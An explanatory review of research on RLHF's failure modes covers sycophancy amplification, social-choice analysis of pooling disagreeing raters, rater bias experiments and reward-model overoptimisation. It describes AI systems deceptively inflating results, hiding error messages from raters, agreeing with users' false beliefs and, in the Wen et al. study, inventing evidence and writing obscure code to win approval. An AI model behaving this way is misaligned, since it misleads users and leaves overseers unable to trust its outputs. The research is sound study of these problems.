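Deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur when the behaviour that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best behaviour does not look best. On average, apparent reward equals true reward plus overestimation minus underestimation. The system that looks best has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the truly best system, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. A system with more overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and one with less underestimation meets the definition of overjustification.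 The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that RLHF learns from unlimited comparisons and then finds the best behaviour for the reward it has learned.

Chat models increasingly do work that users don't see. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can read web pages that the user never looks at and still receive a thumbs-up for its answer. The insurer's assistant might look up a policy, find nothing about groundwater and reply that it has confirmed the cover. A rater who sees only the reply would not know to mark it down.

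In the worked examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. In one example, the agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation failed or that the agent never attempted it. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of empty logs, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a rater who is too suspicious of empty logs teaches the agent to print long logs that the rater would prefer not to read.

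A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs, but not always completely. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, no number of comparisons can show how much the rater values each case. In a small test with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of the four settings, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. They also gave that version the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer has.

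### How tuning spreads a trait

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's belief or choice because it is the user's, even when it is wrong. It often becomes more common after training on preferences, and drew public attention when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the usual training objective:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

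Here Z is the average, over the base model's responses, of exp(βr), the weight by which tuning multiplies each response's probability.

Take any trait g that a response may have, with g = 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the tuned model's responses with the trait is the base model's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z. To find the change, subtract the base model's average of g and put everything over Z. The numerator is then the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

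change in the trait = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

A trait spreads exactly when it covaries positively with the weight across the base model's responses, meaning that responses with the trait have a higher average weight than responses without it.

Suppose a policyholder mistakenly writes that groundwater must surely be covered. The base model agrees with her in 30% of its responses, and each of those earns one point more than a response that corrects her. At β = 1, optimisation multiplies the probability of the agreeing responses by e, about 2.72, relative to the others. Their weight becomes 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 against 0.70 for the rest, so agreement rises to 54%. At β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and agreement reaches 76%.

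If only 1% of the base model's responses agree with her, the same reward gap raises agreement to just 7% at β = 2, but to 60% at β = 5. A base model that almost never goes along with a mistake is therefore fairly safe under moderate optimisation pressure, but not under strong pressure.

Higher pressure can reduce agreement, because the exponential gives very high rewards an outsized influence. In a variation of the example, 30% of responses still start out agreeing and earn one point each, but one in a hundred correcting responses earns three points while the others earn none. Agreement still has the higher average reward. Its share rises to 49% at β = 1 but falls to about 10% by β = 3, because the few excellent corrections then outweigh everything else. The gap in average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when the pressure is weak. A few extremely well-rated sycophantic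 answers can likewise take over under strong pressure.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, a method that leaves the model unchanged, draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The probability that a response outscores the other N − 1 is proportional to U to the power N − 1, where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than it does. This quantity replaces the exponential weight. For example, if 30% of responses agree with the user and all of them outscore the rest, the best of four is an agreeing response 76% of the time.

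### From raters' bias to the reward gap

The formula takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses back to the raters. They use only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average these values across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, this average equals the reward gap. If every mixed pair split 73 to 27 in favour of agreement, the same split that favoured A in the cellar example, the gap would be about one point.

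Agreeing responses can win most comparisons without becoming more common in training. Suppose raters prefer nine-tenths of the agreeing responses to corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth, which are obviously absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Training under weak pressure would therefore make agreement less common. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters badly, the bias guarantees a gap in the same direction only if it is large compared with the misfit.

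The reason raters would favour agreement is less certain. They may know the belief is false but find a supportive answer kinder, or they may share the misconception and pick the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as happens with thumbs-up buttons. If they are right, using separate raters would reduce the bias, but it would not affect raters who prefer kinder answers.

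Because the fault here lies in the comparisons, a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would still encourage agreement. A more accurate reward model would, however, reduce the errors that Kwa and colleagues study.

### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real rewards favour agreement, using three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from sets of factual questions, with a user's opinion added. In one version, the user suggested an answer with a phrase such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

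For each prompt they generated 128 responses, telling the model to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. The supportive responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the accuracy-first responses did on the rest. These results differed little between the three reward models.

Next they split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, and applied best-of-N to responses from a second model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

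The best-of-N result is less surprising than it may look, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the winning responses. But it does show that a gap measured on responses written under instructions to agree or to correct also predicts what happens when a model responds without those instructions. The figure of 30 to 40% needs more caution. The instructions also changed the tone of the responses, and a reward model that favours an encouraging style would appear to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts were also odd tests of sycophancy. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, which is not a false belief. The test also did not cover the much larger reward models, trained on unpublished data, that commercial developers often use.

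### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with one:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and nothing changes. In the example with a one-point gap, λ is 1, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. The model trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model does. But the penalty does not remove the agreement that was there before training, so in three responses out of ten the policyholder would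 still hear that she is covered.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which might be another language model or a small classifier that uses the tuned model's internal activity. Agreement is hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief by leaving something out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which makes the detector another imperfect reward. The formula also applies the penalty only where the user is wrong, so somebody has to establish that first, which in the cellar example means reading the insurance policy.

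They did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that their penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training.

### What the idealisations leave out

The derivation assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern in them, and training that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models learn from limited data and make mistakes about unfamiliar responses, which could strengthen or offset a bias towards agreement. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so a developer can't predict from the value of β in the formula how sycophantic a particular model will become, and has to measure how quickly over-optimisation sets in.

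The proofs by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Skalse and colleagues do not model the raters. They apply equally to a reward written by hand, and they give no estimate of how far a reward learned from comparisons tends to be from the goal. Lang and colleagues model a single rater whose values never change. But when 73 raters prefer one answer about the cellar and 27 prefer the other, there may be no single true reward for the training to recover.

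## Proofs about pooling raters who disagree

Training gives each answer a single reward even when raters disagree, so it has to combine their preferences by some rule, even if the developer never chose one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other ways to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Researchers have used it to identify the rule that reward learning applies and to measure how much people can lose under it.

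### The voting rule behind a reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's income and the criterion the rater applied. Anthropic's public preference data, for instance, combine comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the whole set has no label to distinguish the two.

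They prove that standard reward learning pools these hidden differences by a Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. For responses to a prompt, the equivalent is

Borda(a) = average over the responses b of P(a preferred to b)

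where P is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons on average has a Borda count of 0.7. The theorem is that one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is each response's average win rate. Suppose the current rewards predict that a response will win half its comparisons, but raters choose it in 60% of them. Raising its reward slightly would improve the fit. At the best fit, no such change helps, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so the rewards put responses in the same order as their actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the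 underlying equation back through Bradley and Terry to Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that one set of true rewards generated all the choices, but the proof doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers raters who want different things.

It does need unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any reward. The developer must also draw the two responses in each pair independently from the same source.

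### Why noisy choices can help

Suppose now that the raters of the two cellar answers are policyholders themselves. For the 60% whose policies cover groundwater, the soothing answer A is worth 1 and the exact answer B is worth 0.9. For the 40% whose policies exclude it, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. On average, A is worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94.

If all raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. Nobody can tell from these comparisons which answer has the higher average worth. If A were worth 1 and B worth 0 to the first group, and A 0.9 and B 1 to the second, the raters would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average worth. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons, however many it gets, can always rank responses by average worth.

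The outcome changes if raters choose noisily. Suppose each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with the gap in rewards replaced by s times the gap in the two answers' value to that rater. The higher the sharpness s, the more reliably raters choose the answer they prefer. At s = 1, the first group picks A 52% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, so A gets only 42% of the votes and B wins. At s = 50, both groups choose almost without error, and A wins with 60%. The winner changes from B to A at about s = 16.

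Noise lets strength of preference count because people who barely care vote almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out, while people who care a great deal vote consistently. At high sharpness, a gap of 0.1 produces as reliable a vote as a gap of 1, so strength no longer matters. Coaching these raters to be more consistent would therefore make the result worse. Only noise that depends on the size of the gap has this benefit, since random clicks from a rater tired by a long shift give no information about how much either answer matters.

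Reward learning can also recover the order of average worth when the hidden differences behave like ordinary measurement error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the case where each response's worth varies around its average independently of the others and with the same distribution. Normally distributed errors of judgment fit that description, but it doesn't cover cases where a minority finds one answer worthless.

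### Compromises, duplicates and tactical votes

With more than two responses, a Borda count can depart from average worth in other ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a set of options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so its average worth was still its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than average worth. Option 0.9 ties with option 0.4 on the Borda count, though its average worth is more than twice as high.

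Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptance over depth of support. A Borda count favours the compromise that no group strongly objects to, which may be what a developer wants from a general assistant. Critics have long complained that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see a danger in the opposite policy, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences would cater to whoever felt most strongly.

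The result also depends on which other responses are compared. In the earlier example, where raters always choose what they prefer, suppose the comparison also includes C, a clumsily worded copy of the exact answer, B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so it averages 60%. Answer B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 70% and now gets the highest reward, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Here the copy favours the answer with the higher average worth, but a clumsy copy of a bad answer would give that answer the same advantage. Halpern and colleagues consider the problem especially natural for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

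Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner, which looks like cleaning noise from the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Answer A wins both of its contests, so the step reverses the outcome and puts A first again.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda counts. If A's supporters pretend to prefer the clumsy C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40% and A wins with 60%. One contractor among dozens has little influence and usually no stake in the result, but an organised group of users with access to thumbs-up buttons might have both substantial influence and a stake.

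### How much average worth a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be for people on average. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = highest achievable average worth / average worth the method achieves

in the worst case over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example with 60% and 40%, a method that picks A has a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses noisily, with the same sharpness s. (They write β for this sharpness, which is unrelated to optimisation pressure.)

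If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.08 at s = 1 and 25 at s = 50. As an intermediate case, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time. That implies a sharpness of about 4.6 and a bound of about 2.34.

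The bound comes from populations in which comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Let 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, and let everyone else value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. At s = 4.6, the minority's strong preference for the special answer balances the majority's slight preference against it, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer has an average value of 0.023, against 0.0098 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

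The factor of 2.34 measures how unevenly votes reflect worth. A person who sees a gap of 1 between two responses picks the better one 99% of the time, 49 points above an even split. A person who sees a gap of 0.01 picks it about 51.15% of the time, 1.15 points above. The gaps seen by a hundred such people also add up to 1, but their votes add up to 115 points, 2.34 times as many. Slight preferences spread over many people therefore count for more than one person's strong preference of the same total size.

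Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that doesn't score individual responses, achieves the best possible bound. Training looks for a mix of responses that raters would prefer, at least half the time, to any other mix the model is allowed to produce. This mix therefore at least ties in votes with the one that has the highest average worth. At this sharpness, votes distort worth by a factor of at most 2.34, so the average worth of the mix falls short of the highest by at most that factor.

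RLHF has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. It ranks responses as a Borda count does, comparing each with the average rival, so the proof has to convert votes into worth twice, which squares the conversion factor. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most about 5.5 at s = 4.6. With three or more responses, its worst-case distortion is always higher than Nash learning's, and for sharp choices it is at least about s. These figures are still far better than older results in voting theory, which assume that people always choose what they prefer and give a Borda count infinite distortion.

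Nash learning does not help the 40% whose policies exclude groundwater, because when choices are sharp, A beats B in a straight vote and both methods choose A. The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the model answer different groups differently. If two equally large groups each value only their own favourite response, any fixed mix has an average worth of one half, while a model given the user's group can reach 1. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the paper's method and 1.28 with Nash learning. An insurer's assistant with access to each customer's policy could give each group the right answer about the cellar.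 The old bound still applies if group membership does not help predict what people value.

### A dispute over where the comparisons come from

In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, RLHF does much worse when the tuned model must stay close to the base model in KL divergence. Their lower bound then grows exponentially with the sharpness.

A numerical version of their construction shows the cause. Raters judge answers A, B and C, where C comes from a stronger model and the base model almost never produces it. 4% of raters value B at 1 and the other two answers at 0, while the other 96% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. Suppose 99.9% of the comparisons involving A or B are against C. At s = 4.6, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.4% of the time, so B gets the higher reward, even though A would beat B 69% of the time in a direct comparison. The KL limit prevents the tuned model from giving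 C often, which leaves A and B. The model gives B because of its higher reward, though B's average value is 0.04 and A's is 0.19. At s = 10, a similar population and even more lopsided comparisons produce a ratio of about 500. Nash learning would compare A with B directly and favour A.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF has no finite bound at any sharpness if the developer pairs responses so that the choice of one affects which other response appears beside it. They apply the same warning to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

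*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), argues that RLHF does not always fail when people disagree. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses being compared and the responses the base model gives. In the example, this mismatch is the constant presence of C. If the compared responses are drawn from the base model's own distribution, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Their version of RLHF also clips rewards, so that no response can score above a set limit.

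When the two distributions differ, Oko and colleagues find that the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as s · B. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the base model. If the largest such ratio is 1,000, B is about 7. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

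The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues' construction depends on the mismatch, and they left open what happens without it; Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The later result relies on an assumption about data collection that a developer can check. A developer who asks raters to compare fresh responses from the base model, as in the cellar example, roughly satisfies it, but one who reuses comparisons of answers from an older model or a competitor's may not. The later result makes disagreement among raters a weaker objection to RLHF than it seemed in 2025. It does not remove the loss common to every method, and the constant factor it allows could still make a difference that users would notice.

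### Unanimity and majority rule

Social choice theorists judge voting rules not only by average worth but also by axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to linear rewards, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They showed that Bradley-Terry reward learning, and a broad family of methods like it, can break two basic axioms. The first, unanimity, requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. The second, agreement with the majority, requires that if some ranking matches the majority's view on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.

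The example with the clumsy copy already breaks the second axiom, since a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, yet B comes first. A Borda count never breaks unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every other rival. The restriction to a weighted sum causes that failure. Suppose the reward can depend only on an answer's warmth and its precision:

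| Answer | Warmth | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 1 |

Everyone likes precision a little, but 60% of raters mainly want warmth and 40% dislike it. The first group ranks the answers D, C, A, B and the second ranks them A, B, C, D, so every rater prefers A to B. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of every pair gives warmth a weight of about 0.05 and precision a weight of about −0.18, so B scores higher than A. Precision gets a negative weight because a weighted sum can't otherwise put C well above B without putting D much too far above both.

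Commercial reward models are large neural networks that can represent far more than two features, so they are better able to avoid such mistakes. But they also use one set of parameters for all prompts, and a compromise that improves the fit on other prompts could in principle override the raters' unanimous view on one.

The axioms can also conflict with average worth. In the example with 60% and 40%, following the majority means choosing the answer worth 0.60 on average over the one worth 0.94. Gölz and colleagues found a similar conflict when each person supplies several comparisons. A method could then look for patterns within one person's choices and perhaps discover the special answer that 2.3% of people value highly. But a widely accepted axiom rules out favouring a response that loses a majority vote against every other, and the best answer on average may be such a response. A method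 that satisfies the axiom can't then favour that answer, even if it can identify it. Developers can use mathematics to work out which rules are compatible with which standards, but somebody still has to choose the standard.

### People without a vote

All these results assume that the people who supply comparisons are the population the model should serve. Suppose the insurer recruits raters only from the 60% of policyholders whose policies cover groundwater. These raters prefer A at any sharpness, and A is worth more to them, so the method achieves a distortion of 1, the best possible. But across all policyholders, A is still worth only 0.60, while an available alternative is worth 0.94.

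Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that combines a skewed pool of raters with the neglect of strong preferences. A company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and find information about Pell Grants, a form of federal aid for low-income students, a slight nuisance. Poorer customers are outnumbered, and students who aren't customers give no feedback. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grants less often, which helps the majority slightly but can deprive a poorer student of the information needed to pay for college.

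A developer could give some groups' comparisons more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses how slightly changing the weight of each source of training data affects average welfare. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across the sources. The weighting is optimal only if each effect is zero, so reweighting can often improve the outcome. To choose the weights, however, a developer would need to know how much each group values the responses, which comparisons don't fully reveal. Reweighting also can't help a group that supplied no comparisons, because it has no data to weight.

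Inviting everyone to rate wouldn't fully solve this either, because policyholders may judge a reply only by what it does for the person who asked and overlook its effect on everyone's premiums.

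## Experiments on raters and reward models

In 2023 Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice would solve, and fundamental ones, which would take a method other than RLHF to overcome. Vendors often pay raters per item, which encourages them to hurry, but a developer can pay them differently. A developer can also show raters more of what a system did, so the limited view that Lang and colleagues analyse is tractable too. One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time. Another is that a persuasive answer can mislead them, so training that rewards approval also rewards misleading people.

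Casper and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is soft. For example, they class careless mistakes as tractable, although no developer can eliminate them. It can also be hard to tell which kind of problem an experiment has found. If a rater overlooks a groundwater exclusion in a forty-page insurance policy, the rater may have had too little time or found the contract too difficult. An experimenter can separate the two causes by giving raters more time, more information or some help, and seeing whether they improve. Few experiments have done this, so researchers can disagree about what the results show.

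### What raters overlook

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked contractors to find flaws in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted and made hard to detect. The contractors had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least nine times out of ten. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people miss over half of the critical errors in summaries even with unlimited time, and treat the problem as fundamental.

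The 27% figure is for errors designed to escape notice, so it probably overstates how often raters miss ordinary ones. The contractors were also told to read only as much of each passage as they needed, and some may have read too little. But they had the source text, which raters of chat answers often don't.

Without a source to check, raters may judge an answer's accuracy partly by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers score 900 texts for overall quality by their own standards, while another group marked each text for ten types of error. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the user's request did.

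The second group also had trouble judging each fault separately. Some texts were responses to a different prompt from the one shown. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of a response and let it influence their other judgements.

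In their next experiment, the three researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. The workers even found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

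The same bias would favour the soothing answer about the flooded cellar, because it sounds more confident than the exact one. Raters may prefer it because it is kinder, and they may also be less likely to notice that it is wrong.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its overall quality score. They point out that this doesn't show which causes the other, since raters may perceive good answers as more confident. The people who gave the expert judgments also knew the hypothesis. Evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive is limited. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers earned the same quality scores, but those models differed from it in many other ways.

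### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Saunders and Hosking's teams tested people on fixed sets of texts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

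For each question about a passage, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 judges, recruited through Upwork, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether programs were correct, with ten minutes for each program, and could run the code on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with one based on people's judgments of similar answers. They had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because they had seen judges rely on similarly simple tests.

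| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. With the other question-answering reward, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

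The judges used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so reduced effort doesn't explain their additional errors. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

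The outputs suggest how the training had this effect. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version argued consistently and supplied plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few separate functions. Judges couldn't easily follow it, so they relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

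A passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) takes about fifteen minutes to read, so three minutes is short. By Casper and colleagues' criteria, part of the problem is tractable because a developer could give raters more time, though Wen and colleagues did not test whether this would help.

### What the trained models had not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a more serious weakness in the experiment, which they found while trying to build on it. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of examples the shortened passage did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage. The model being trained therefore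 usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original settings, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter. Its reward rose and its accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could process them, and let it reason before answering. With these changes, both reward and accuracy rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

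They also ran the new model with the old truncation. It learned little, as expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, yet it disappeared while the text was still missing, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. Their test for reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, so it would not count a model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. In the programming setting, the audit found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody reran that experiment.

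Wen and colleagues replied that they had left information out deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. Their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as standard practice. But the situation they describe does occur. The raters who judged the answers about the cellar had never seen the insurance policy, and neither had the model. The experiment still shows that people approve many more wrong answers after a model has trained on a reward that can't distinguish right from wrong. Its figures don't measure how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation, and the audit's result suggests that a model will often learn to answer correctly when it can.

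### The rise and fall of the true score

Even with ideal raters, a reward model copies their judgment imperfectly, and training can exploit the difference. Measuring this effect with people would take a vast number of judgments, because the language model's outputs must be checked against the intended goal throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses in which the preferred response was always the one the large model scored higher. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and tracked the large one's score.

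That true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-N: true score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how soon over-optimisation starts to lower it. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the true score, with the base model at zero.

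Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, values invented to show the shape of the best-of-N curve. Keeping the best of 4 responses gives a d of 0.80 and a true score of 0.64. The true score rises to 0.90 with 16 responses and peaks at 1.00 with about 150. It then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 responses and 0.66 with 60,000, about the same as with 4. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after looking at experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000, so the fit is better evidence than if they had only matched a curve to data they had already seen.

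Reinforcement learning takes more KL divergence both to improve the model and to make it worse, since the term that lowers the score grows only with the logarithm of d. The results for the two methods are much more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score than against KL divergence. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both, and a developer can't assume that a safe limit for one is safe for the other.

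Larger reward models led to higher true scores, and the constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a new size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the true score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A larger language model gained less from the training and did not over-optimise any faster.

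Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the true score that training could reach at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. This fits Kwa and colleagues' doubts about the penalty.

The true score would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and light-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' reassuring case. It fell, so the errors must have been of another sort, such as errors from features that go with quality in ordinary responses but not in extreme ones.

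The design isolates the damage from imperfectly copying the large reward model, but this is also its main limitation. The large model learned from raters, so it presumably shares their blind spots. If it overrates confident answers, those inflated scores count as true in this experiment.

### Later tests with more data and other methods

Over-optimisation also occurs when developers tune the language model directly on the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true goal. The formula fits with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fits about as well as the formula, so these data don't establish that the logarithm belongs in the formula. Smaller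 models were especially prone to exploit length, but correcting the training for length did not reduce over-optimisation.

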